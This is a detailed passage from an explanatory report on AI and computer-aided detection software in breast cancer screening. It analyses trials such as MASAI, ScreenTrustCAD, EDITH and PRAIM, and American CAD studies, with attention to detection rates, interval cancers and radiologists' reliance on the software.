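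### Sorting and marking in MASAI

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without software. In the other group, two radiologists read the mammograms that the Transpara software had given its top score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

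The sorting rule alone can account for the reduction in workload. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations were read by only one radiologist. For 100 women, that means 110 readings instead of 200, a fall of 45%, which is close to the 44% measured in the trial.

Sánchez reported interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported final rates for the whole trial of 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, a rise of 29%.

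Two years of follow-up then showed how many women in each group developed an interval cancer. The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
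| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and was similar across age groups and breast densities. It appeared for invasive cancers but not for cancers confined to the ducts.

### How far the trial rules out harm

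The trial's main purpose was to check that interval cancers did not become more common. Gommers and colleagues used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20%, so the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20.

The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. In a group of this size, that is 33 fewer to 17 more than the 93 in the control group.

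MASAI narrowly showed non-inferiority for interval cancers in the software group. If each group had had 93 interval cancers, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.33, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority. MASAI is good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers, but weak evidence for the 12% reduction that ecancer reports, because chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.41).

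The interval cancers in the software group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 vs 89), fewer were larger than 20 mm or otherwise advanced (38 vs 48), and fewer were of the more aggressive subtypes (43 vs 59). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only, and each could be due to chance.

### More extra cancers than avoided interval cancers

Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, and chance would seldom produce a gap of 65.

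Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screen, and some might never have harmed the woman. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* supports the first explanation. Among women with a screen-detected cancer and earlier mammograms on file, 41.9% had received the software's top score at the previous screen, compared with 9.1% of women with a negative screening result.

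*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this to suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble can also be small and invasive. The next screening round will be more informative, because the software group should then have fewer cancers than the control group if the software mainly brought diagnoses forward.

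The surplus may also explain part of the gain in sensitivity. If 355 cancers in each group were due to appear within two years, and the other 65 in the software group were early finds, then the radiologists with software found all of the 355 except the 82 interval cancers, a sensitivity of 77%. On this assumption, a little under half of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from having fewer interval cancers. The rest comes from counting the 65 early finds as detected, when similar cancers in the control group would not have appeared within two years and so could not be counted as missed.

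### Why MASAI cannot settle the question of independence

MASAI changed both the number of readers and the information they saw. The trial had no group in which radiologists read the same sorted examinations with the software's score and marks hidden.

Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because of the software's marks, or because they looked more closely at the mammograms of the tenth of women with the highest scores. A radiologist who knew that a score was low might also have searched less carefully or dismissed a doubtful finding. Total detection could therefore have risen even if radiologists found slightly fewer cancers among women with low scores.

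Of 949 cancers in Norwegian data that were found by two radiologists working without the software, 880 scored 10. The other 69, or 7.3%, would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule. According to *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, which draws on the same cancers, 26 of the 69 scored 7 or less.

If the 262 cancers found in MASAI's control group followed the same pattern, about 19 would have had a score below 10. If one reader finds 91% as many cancers as two, as in England, single reading would miss about two of the 19. If low scores also made radiologists miss more cancers, to the extent seen in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, they would miss about half of the 19. A gain of 76 cancers would hide either loss, and the confidence interval for interval cancers is wide enough to include both.

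Cancers in low-scoring examinations can still be clearly visible. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, a little over half of the examinations scored 5 or less, and these contained 7 of the 68 cancers found at screening. A panel of radiologists judged six of the seven to be clearly visible. Three of the seven were small and had an excellent prognosis, but three others measured 20 mm. An attentive single reader should find most cancers like these, so it matters whether a low score makes her less attentive. These seven probably make low-scoring cancers seem easier to find than they are, because the set excludes those that the original radiologists missed.

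The MASAI researchers list other limits. The trial used one software product and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Less experienced readers might gain more from the software's marks, or be more likely to follow the software when it is wrong.

### Separate opinions in ScreenTrustCAD

ScreenTrustCAD, reported by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, used a paired design in which two radiologists and the software each assessed every examination. The radiologists' first readings were independent of the software, and a flag from either radiologist or the software sent the case to the consensus meeting.

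The study covered nearly 55,000 women screened between April 2021 and June 2022. It used a product from Lunit, which paid for part of the research, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023).

Because all three opinions were recorded, the researchers could count the cancers that each combination would have brought to the meeting and that were then recalled at the meeting. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives 250 for two radiologists and 261 for one radiologist with the software. The ratio is 1.04, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09, so the true difference could be between zero and about 22 more cancers. As in CADET II, the paired design keeps this interval narrow. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that all three together did better than two radiologists alone.

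These counts show more clearly than MASAI what an independent software reader adds, because the software could not have influenced any radiologist at the first reading. But they may not apply exactly to a programme with one radiologist and software, because every radiologist in the study knew that a colleague was reading the same images. The meeting also took place only once for each woman, and the software's flags were among the reasons for discussion, so the figure of 250 is not necessarily what two radiologists would have found in a hospital without software.

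Like the totals in CADET II, these counts do not show how often the radiologists and the software miss the same cancers.

### What the consensus meeting did with the software's flags

A later analysis followed the 5,489 cases that went to the meeting, 1,348 of which ended in recall. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports the share recalled and how many of the recalled women had cancer. The last column is the product of these two figures.

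| Flagged by | Recalled by the meeting | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 cases discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist and the software | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

The meeting was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single radiologist as a woman flagged only by the software. Yet about twice as many cancers were found per case discussed when only the software had flagged the case. The meeting recalled about 29 women for each cancer found among cases flagged by a single radiologist, compared with between four and five among cases flagged only by the software.

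Those at the meeting evidently wanted more convincing signs before acting on the software's flags, but they did not necessarily dismiss many cancers. The 4.6% were presumably the clearest cases, and the cancer rate among the next most suspicious cases would have been below 22%. Some of the software's false alarms may also have been easy for a radiologist to recognise. Finding out how many cancers the stricter standard missed would require following the dismissed women until their next screen. Still, if those at the meeting had been willing to recall 29 women per cancer in both groups, they could have recalled many more of the women flagged only by the software.

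The meeting also recalled a larger share of women flagged by two radiologists (57.2%) than of women flagged by one radiologist and the software (38.6%). But among recalled women, those flagged by one radiologist and the software were the most likely to have cancer.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* says the first results had raised concerns because radiologists seemed to agree with the software too often when its flags were wrong and too seldom when they were right. Either problem can arise even if everyone reads independently at first, because the people who make the final decision know what the software has flagged.

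A missing flag can also influence the meeting. Suppose one radiologist notices a faint cancer that the other radiologist and the software both missed. Her independent reading has worked as it should, but those at the meeting may treat the missing flag as a reason to overrule her. A lone reader makes the same error when she trusts an image because the software left it unmarked.

The results do not show how often the software's opinion influenced the meeting's decision. The meeting recalled 14.2% of cases flagged by one radiologist alone and 38.6% of those flagged by both one radiologist and the software. But the second group also contained far more cancer, so the meeting might have recalled a larger share of it even without knowing the software's opinion. To separate the two explanations, half of the meetings would have to take place without that information.

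### Flags that only the software raises

The arbitrators in the London study by Warren and colleagues were similarly reluctant. Of the correct flags for cancers diagnosed only after the screen, they upheld 41% when two people had read the images and 25% when one person and the software had.

The arbitrators saw boxes around suspicious areas but no scores, so they could not tell a flag that had barely passed the threshold from a strong one. They were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the cases where they wrongly overruled it, compared with 48% of all cases they arbitrated with it. False boxes may have contributed, since the wrongly overruled cases averaged 1.27 of them, compared with 0.52 across all cancer cases.

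Replacing the second reader with software also increases arbitration. Warren and colleagues found that the share of women whose cases needed it rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the centre that arbitrates every recall. Arbitrators who face more cases, most of them false alarms, have a reason to dismiss the software's flags more readily. The researchers suggest showing the software's confidence in each mark and having it compare the images with earlier mammograms. They also mention recalling women with very high scores without arbitration, which would prevent arbitrators from dismissing correct flags but also from catching false ones.

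Adding the software to two human readers, instead of replacing one, gives an extra chance to find a cancer. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes such a scheme in Hungary, introduced first at one centre and then more widely. After ordinary double reading, cases that the software flagged went to an additional arbitration. This could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, at least as many as a second human reader usually adds. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which developed such software.

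The British GEMINI study also used an extra review of this kind. Pickover (2026), in *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload*, reports that the software could raise detection by 10.4%. GEMINI's design let the researchers simulate several ways of using the software, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, but the study did not randomly assign women to different ways of reading. As with other simulations, readers might behave differently if they really worked without a colleague.

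The German PRAIM study is much larger, but it was an observational study of routine use.

### The design of EDITH

EDITH is the first of these trials to randomise women between software used after the reader and software used before. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April 2025 as the planned start, but Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that the first site, in Cambridgeshire, did not begin until November 2026. In early December, The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that nearly 700,000 women would be invited. About 30 screening centres are due to take part.

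The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), sets a target of 660,000 women and describes three arms:

| | Human readers | What they know of the software's result | Cases sent to arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Two | There is no software | Disagreements |
| Software after the reader | One | Nothing when she reads | Disagreements between reader and software |
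| Software before the reader | One if the software rates the likelihood of cancer as low, two if high | The software's decision | Disagreements, and every case with a very high score |

A computer randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three arms, so all women screened at a centre on the same day have their images read in the same way. Each centre runs all three arms with one software product, which the researchers also choose at random. Towards the end of the trial, they plan to run the competing products on the same stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine.

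According to the register, at least one person looks at every image and at least two make the final decision about cancer. The statement about two people cannot apply to a woman whose images are classified as normal by both the only reader and the software.

The arm in which software reads second resembles the pairing of one radiologist with software in ScreenTrustCAD. The arm in which software sorts cases first resembles MASAI, but adds a rule that a very high score always leads to arbitration, so only the arbitrators can overrule such a score.

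University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a short set-up phase at each centre, during which two experts read mammograms as usual but may also consider the software's result. This lets them learn how the software behaves before the trial, but they may then carry expectations about it into the arm where they read mammograms before the software analyses them.

### What EDITH could show about independence

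The two main outcomes are the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. The researchers will compare each software arm with the control arm. They will regard a difference of at least one cancer per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful, based on the interim results of MASAI. They will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000 women.

A benefit or a harm must be large to meet the trial's threshold for cancers. A software arm could lose a second reader's entire contribution of 0.7 to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 and still differ from the control arm by less than the threshold. With about 220,000 women in each arm, the estimate should be precise to within about 0.6 per 1,000, or somewhat less precise after accounting for the grouping by clinic day. A loss of 0.7 could therefore show up in the results, and the confidence interval matters as well as the trial's conclusion.

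If the software cannot process a woman's images, for instance because she has breast implants, two human readers assess them, but the researchers still count her in the arm to which she was assigned. This reflects how a programme would work in practice, but it also makes the arms slightly more alike. In the London data, the software could not read 8.7% of examinations.

EDITH will also measure interval-cancer rates much more precisely than MASAI. At the English rate of about 3 per 1,000 over three years, each arm would have roughly 660 interval cancers, compared with fewer than 100 in each arm of MASAI. If two arms had equal rates, the confidence interval for their ratio would run from about 0.9 to 1.1, so the trial could detect a moderate increase.

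The two software arms differ both in the number of human readers and in whether a reader sees the software's result, so comparing the whole arms would not isolate the effect of seeing it. Among women with low scores, however, the arms are almost the same. In both, one person reads the images, the software has found nothing that calls for recall, and disagreements go to arbitration. The main difference is that the reader knows the software's assessment in only one arm. If readers find fewer cancers among these women when they know the assessment, the most likely reason is that the low score influenced them.

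The register does not list this comparison, although the researchers plan to study reader behaviour. The comparison would also rest on a small share of the cancers. At 9 cancers per 1,000 women, each arm would have about 2,000 cancers, and about 145 of them would have low scores if the Norwegian share of 7.3% applied. A drop of a quarter in that number would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The software products and their thresholds will differ from those in Norway, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

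Arbitration will remain a difficulty. Fiona Gilbert, who helps lead EDITH, told O'Hare of Imperial College London that the London study would help the trial decide how to handle cases that a person considers negative and the software considers positive. If arbitrators see the software's output, a low detection rate in the arm where the software reads second could mean either that the software found few extra cancers or that the arbitrators dismissed the ones it found. The trial will record how often cases go to arbitration, but telling these explanations apart also requires following up the women whom the arbitrators did not recall.

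The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists, welcomed the start of recruitment but warned in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that the trial would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists to reduce delays for patients. O'Hare puts the shortage of clinical radiologists at 29%, or almost 2,000 people. When the government announced the funding, the college's president, Katharine Halliday, had said in *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH* that AI also carried "major risks" and that expert clinical oversight would be essential.

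The English trial's first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve women over the next three years. If recruitment takes that long, the three-year count of interval cancers among the last women screened will not be complete until late 2032.

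## Software in routine screening

When Gilbert and colleagues published CADET II in 2008, American radiologists were already using CAD for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Records of routine use cover far more women than most trials, and some of the radiologists had years to get used to the software. But the use of CAD was not randomized, so any comparison has to allow for differences between clinics, readers and years.

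### How early CAD spread in the United States

American radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, three years after the FDA approved it. That year Congress voted to require Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, to pay for CAD, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

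Payment was not the only reason for using CAD. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) quotes an editorial by Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center. Berry noted that CAD came built into digital mammography equipment, that Medicare paid $16.50 for it in 2008, and that readers found the marks comforting, perhaps wrongly. He added that relying on the marks, or on their absence, might be an effective defence in a malpractice suit.

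Most American clinics added CAD to a single reader instead of using it to replace a second reader. If the reader and the software both missed a cancer, no other reader looked at the images.

### Clinics before and after CAD

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led two studies using data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. The first, published in 2007, covers 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD in that period, all using the ImageChecker. The second, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), covers more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD.

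The table shows the adopting facilities before and after the change. The figures for the second study come from Yee and NEJM Clinician.

| | First study, before | First study, after | Second study, before | Second study, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
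| Invasive cancers per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the first study, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be due to chance, because only 156 women at these facilities had a cancer after a screen with CAD. Fenton and colleagues calculated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each extra cancer found, assuming the gain in sensitivity was real.

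Before adopting CAD, the seven facilities recalled a smaller share of women than the 36 that never adopted it, which recalled 11.2%. Some of the later rise at the seven might therefore have happened without CAD, because clinics with unusual rates tend to move towards the average. But their recall rate rose well above the average, although their patients and radiologists had hardly changed.

The second study had many more cancers and found a much smaller rise in recalls. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same with and without CAD after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.75 to 1.24). The invasive cancers that radiologists found with CAD were no smaller or less advanced than those found without it. Detection fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000, but NEJM Clinician reports that sensitivity did not change, so harm from CAD is a less likely explanation than a lower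 rate of cancer among the women screened in the later years.

In both studies, any benefit seemed limited to ductal carcinoma in situ. These cancers often show up as calcifications, which early CAD marked more reliably than masses. Neither increase was statistically significant.

### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) used the consortium's records of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had read 495,818 of these with CAD and 129,807 without. The researchers counted the cancers diagnosed within a year of the screen or before the next screen, whichever came first.

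Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did, and 107 used it for some mammograms but not others. The last group matters most for studying reliance on CAD, because differences in skill between radiologists who choose CAD and those who don't cannot distort a comparison within this group. These 107 read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and 45,990 without.

| | All radiologists, with CAD | All radiologists, without | The 107, with CAD | The 107, without |
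|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all radiologists, CAD made no measurable difference to sensitivity, specificity or the cancer detection rate, which was 4.1 per 1,000 with or without it. Radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD, 1.2 cases per 1,000 compared with 0.9 without it, and this difference was statistically significant.

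The 107 radiologists missed more cancers when they used CAD. Their sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower, so they found about 0.3 fewer cancers per 1,000 women screened, of whom about 5 had cancer. That loss is a little under half the number of cancers a second reader adds in the European programmes.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. At the average cancer rate, the mammograms that these radiologists read without CAD included about 230 cancers, of which they missed roughly two dozen. After adjustment, the odds of recalling a woman with cancer were 0.53 times as high with CAD (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Starting from a sensitivity of 89.6%, that interval would mean a fall of between 0.3 and 18 percentage points. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was one of several subgroup analyses.

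Comparing each radiologist's own readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill but not differences in workplace. Some of the radiologists used CAD at one site and worked without it at another, where the women, the equipment or the pace of work may have differed. The researchers adjusted this comparison for the women's age, ethnicity and time since the last mammogram. They did not adjust it for breast density, which was missing from 40% of all records without CAD. Lehman and colleagues also mention that clinics may have used CAD more often for mammograms that were hard to read.

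The records do not include which cancers the software marked, so they cannot directly link the lower sensitivity to missing prompts. A rough check is possible using the same balance of gains and losses as in reader experiments. If the software missed a quarter of the cancers, as in the British trial of early CAD, and correct prompts never helped, a 6.3-point drop in overall sensitivity would require missing prompts to cause a 25-point drop on the cancers the software missed. In the British trial, the drop on those cancers was about 2 points. Either radiologists who use CAD every day rely on it much more than the readers in that trial did, or missing prompts explain only a small part of the difference.

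Radiologists may also have needed stronger suspicion to recall a woman when they used CAD. This would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Both changes were seen among the 107 radiologists, although the change in specificity could be due to chance. A separate analysis of the 135 radiologists who had read at least one cancer suggests that a higher threshold for recall does not fully explain the results. The researchers estimated how well these radiologists could separate cancers from normal cases at any threshold, and they did worse with CAD (adjusted area under the curve 0.84, compared with 0.88 without it). But some of the 135 had read only with CAD or only without it, so differences between radiologists could have contributed.

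The result also resembles Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that prompts worsen the performance of the most skilled readers, because radiologists who find nine in ten cancers unaided have more room to get worse than to improve.

### A practice that gave up its second reader

The most favourable American comparison comes from Charlotte Radiology, a large practice in North Carolina. Matthew Gromet, the head of its breast imaging section, published the study in 2008, and Yee (2008) describes it in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Two radiologists read each screening mammogram until 2003, when the practice switched to one radiologist with CAD. Gromet compared 112,413 examinations from before the switch with 118,808 from after it, all read by the same nine radiologists.

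| | First of two readers | Both readers together | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.2% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Sensitivity | 81.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.12 | 4.46 | 4.20 |

According to Health Imaging's *Study shows breast CAD enhances single-reader performance*, a single reader using CAD had a lower recall rate and higher sensitivity than two readers, but only the difference in recall rate was statistically significant. Gromet concluded that CAD was an effective alternative for practices that could not afford a second reader.

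The number of cancers found is weaker evidence for CAD than the sensitivity is. CAD seems to raise sensitivity by nine points over the first reader alone, but one reader with CAD found only 0.08 more cancers per 1,000, while a second reader added 0.34. Dividing the cancers found by the sensitivity gives the total known to the practice, which was 5.1 per 1,000 before the switch to CAD and 4.6 after.

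Fewer women may have had cancer in the later years, in which case the sensitivity of 90.4% may be right. Alternatively, the practice may have learned of fewer of the cancers its radiologists missed. If cancer was as common as before the switch, sensitivity with CAD was only about 83%, hardly better than the first reader's. The difference in detection between CAD and two readers could be due to chance, so the study is compatible both with CAD fully replacing the second reader and with CAD adding almost nothing.

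The first readers also imperfectly represent a radiologist who works alone, because they knew a colleague would read the same images.

### Why the American results disagree

Experience with the software may explain some of the disagreement about recalls. Gromet's radiologists had each read an average of 13,201 mammograms with CAD by the end of his study, compared with 821 in Fenton's first study. Radiologists new to CAD may recall women because of prompts they would later learn to dismiss. The recall rate rose by 3.1 percentage points in Fenton's first study and by 0.5 in the second, in which facilities had used CAD for longer on average. Lehman and colleagues found no rise.

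This pattern fits gradual learning, but the studies also differ in their facilities, years and type of mammogram. In Fenton's first study, the effect of CAD did not change detectably over time, and leaving out the first three months at each facility made little difference.

Experience with CAD does not seem to have helped radiologists find more cancers. When Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year of using CAD from their main analysis, the results stayed the same. Radiologists who have learned to dismiss nearly all prompts will probably also dismiss some correct ones, as the readers in the London study did.

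Yee cites a 2001 study in which Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey screened 12,860 women and found almost 20% more cancers with CAD. As in the London study, the radiologists recorded an opinion before and after seeing the prompts, so a less careful first search would have made the gain look larger.

Fenton and Lehman compared complete readings with CAD to complete readings without it, so a careless first search by the radiologist would worsen the results for CAD. Fenton suggested to Yee that radiologists may also use CAD less strictly in daily work than in a study with a protocol. Routine records do not show whether radiologists looked at the images before the prompts, as the FDA had required, or after them.

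### PRAIM in the German programme

In routine screening in Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with at least one head radiologist at a consensus conference. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could use either deep-learning software from the German company Vara or their usual viewer. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

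The software rates how suspicious each examination is. It labels the least suspicious examinations as normal, and radiologists see this label in their list of cases before they open the images. For the most suspicious examinations, it provides a "safety net". The radiologist reads these without any marks, and only if she calls the examination normal does an alert show her the suspicious region and prompt her to reconsider. The manufacturer set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would get the normal label and 1.5% would be eligible for an alert. The remaining examinations get neither a label nor an alert.

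The researchers counted a woman in the software group if at least one of her two radiologists had submitted a report through the software's viewer. Of the 260,739 women in this group, 152,970 had one radiologist who used the viewer and another who did not see the software's results. For the other 107,769, both radiologists used it. The main results combine both sets of women.

| | With software, raw | Without, raw | With software, adjusted | Without, adjusted |
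|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, radiologists using the software found 17.6% more cancers (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) than those without it, or about one more per 1,000 women. The two groups recalled women at about the same rate.

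Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of that extra one cancer per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 0.4 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Radiologists using the software also found fewer invasive cancers of the most aggressive grade, 0.6 per 1,000 compared with 0.8 without it. That difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers compared many subgroups, but these are the most important cancers for a programme to detect.

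### How the choice of viewer biased the comparison

The adjustment reverses the difference in recalls and more than doubles the difference in cancers found, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether it is right. It was needed because radiologists could see the normal label before deciding which viewer to use. Some read all the examinations labelled normal in the software's viewer, where they could list them separately, and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest.

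Radiologists had practical reasons for reading suspicious examinations without the software. At first, the software's viewer lacked some useful tools, such as one for enlarging all four images together. It was also easier to display everyone's annotations at the conference if all readers had used the same viewer. This habit put more of the suspicious examinations, and therefore more of the cancers, in the group without the software. The researchers learned of it from radiologists during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

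Splitting the published counts by label makes the bias visible. The rates below are calculated from those counts.

| | Labelled normal, with software | Labelled normal, without | Other, with software | Other, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 154,891 | 107,164 | 105,848 | 93,915 |
| Discussed at a conference, per 1,000 | 52 | 51 | 230 | 176 |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12 | 11 | 92 | 70 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 15.7 | 12.5 |

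Nearly all the cancers were in examinations not labelled normal, which made up 41% of the group with the software and 47% of the group without it. If both groups had matched the study's overall mix of examinations, radiologists would have found 6.9 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.6 without it, close to the adjusted figures.

Eisemann and colleagues also had to adjust for who read the images, because some teams of radiologists used the software's viewer much more than others. They estimated the probability p that a given team would read an examination with a given label in that viewer. They then used overlap weighting, which gives an examination a weight of 1 − p if the team read it with the software and p if the team read it without. Teams that almost always or almost never used the software therefore get little weight, and most of the weight goes to teams that used both viewers.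 The researchers had tried several methods on simulated data, and only this one removed the bias and was precise enough.

The fall in the software group's recall rate from 44.5 to 37.4 per 1,000 seems to come mainly from the adjustment for readers, because correcting for the label alone would make the rate look even higher. Teams that used the software a lot apparently recalled more women in general.

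The adjustment treats all examinations without the normal label alike, although some were much more suspicious than others. Of the examinations without that label, 3.7% in the software group were suspicious enough for an alert, compared with 3.3% in the other group. The software group may therefore have had somewhat more cancers to find. Its detection rate also suggests this. Excluding the 204 cancers found after an alert, its radiologists still found 13.7 cancers per 1,000 of these examinations, compared with 12.5 in the other group. Differences between the teams may account for part of this gap.

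As a further check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the software, which should have shown no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. A bias large enough to produce half the reported gain would fit within that range. When they also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, the gain was 17.6%. PRAIM is good evidence that radiologists found more cancers with the software, but the size of the gain is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random.

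### Alerts after a normal reading

In the software group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 of them, after they had called the examination normal.

| | Examinations | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Alert shown | 2,233 | |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

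The 204 cancers make up 12% of the cancers found in the software group, or 0.8 per 1,000 women screened. A second human reader adds about as many. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this is true only if the other radiologist had also called the examination normal, because a case goes to the conference if either reader finds it suspicious.

Radiologists took these alerts much more seriously than the readers in the London study took the prompts of early CAD. The median reading time was 99 seconds for an examination in the safety net, compared with 30 for one on which the software gave no assessment. An important reason is probably that the alerts were rare. Early CAD produced about 2,000 prompts per 1,000 women, while the safety net produced fewer than nine alerts. Each radiologist saw about 20 alerts in the whole study, and one in eleven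 led to a cancer diagnosis.

This order also protects the radiologist's own judgement. She must commit to a reading before she sees any software output for these examinations, and the software can then only prompt her to add a suspicion, not to drop one. She could still read less carefully because she expects an alert, as Alberdi and colleagues suspect happened with early CAD, and she may take the absence of an alert as confirmation of her reading. The counts of accepted alerts do not show either effect.

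Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Some of the women flagged may have had a cancer that the software correctly identified, and others may have avoided a needless recall. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow them for two to three years to find out.

In the Hungarian scheme that Ng and colleagues described, the software was used even later, after both radiologists had finished. Flagged cases went to an extra arbitration, so the readers did not have to respond to alerts. Eisemann and colleagues note that most of the additional cancers found this way were aggressive, so the gain was probably not mainly overdiagnosis.

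### Cancers that the software had labelled normal

The normal label is a greater risk to the radiologist's independent judgment than the alert, because she sees it before she reads the mammogram. If the software labels a mammogram with cancer as normal, she sees that wrong opinion before forming her own. Eisemann and colleagues write that the label "may exploit automation bias and contribute to reducing the recall rate", which they count among its benefits, but the same bias could make a radiologist dismiss a cancer.

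Radiologists with the software found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations labelled normal, so they did not simply accept the label. Radiologists without it found 25 among 107,164. At that rate, the first group would have found 36, or 16 more than it did. Chance can just about explain the gap. Part of it may also have arisen because radiologists who noticed something suspicious in an examination labelled normal switched to their usual viewer before reporting it.

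Conference rates also suggest that the label made radiologists using the software less likely to raise a suspicion. Among unlabelled examinations, they sent 30% more to a conference than radiologists working without the software, and accepted alerts explain only a small part of that difference. If they were generally quicker to raise a suspicion, one would expect them to send more of the labelled examinations too, but both groups sent about 5% of those. The comparison is rough, because the groups differed in their readers and probably also in how suspicious the unlabelled examinations were.

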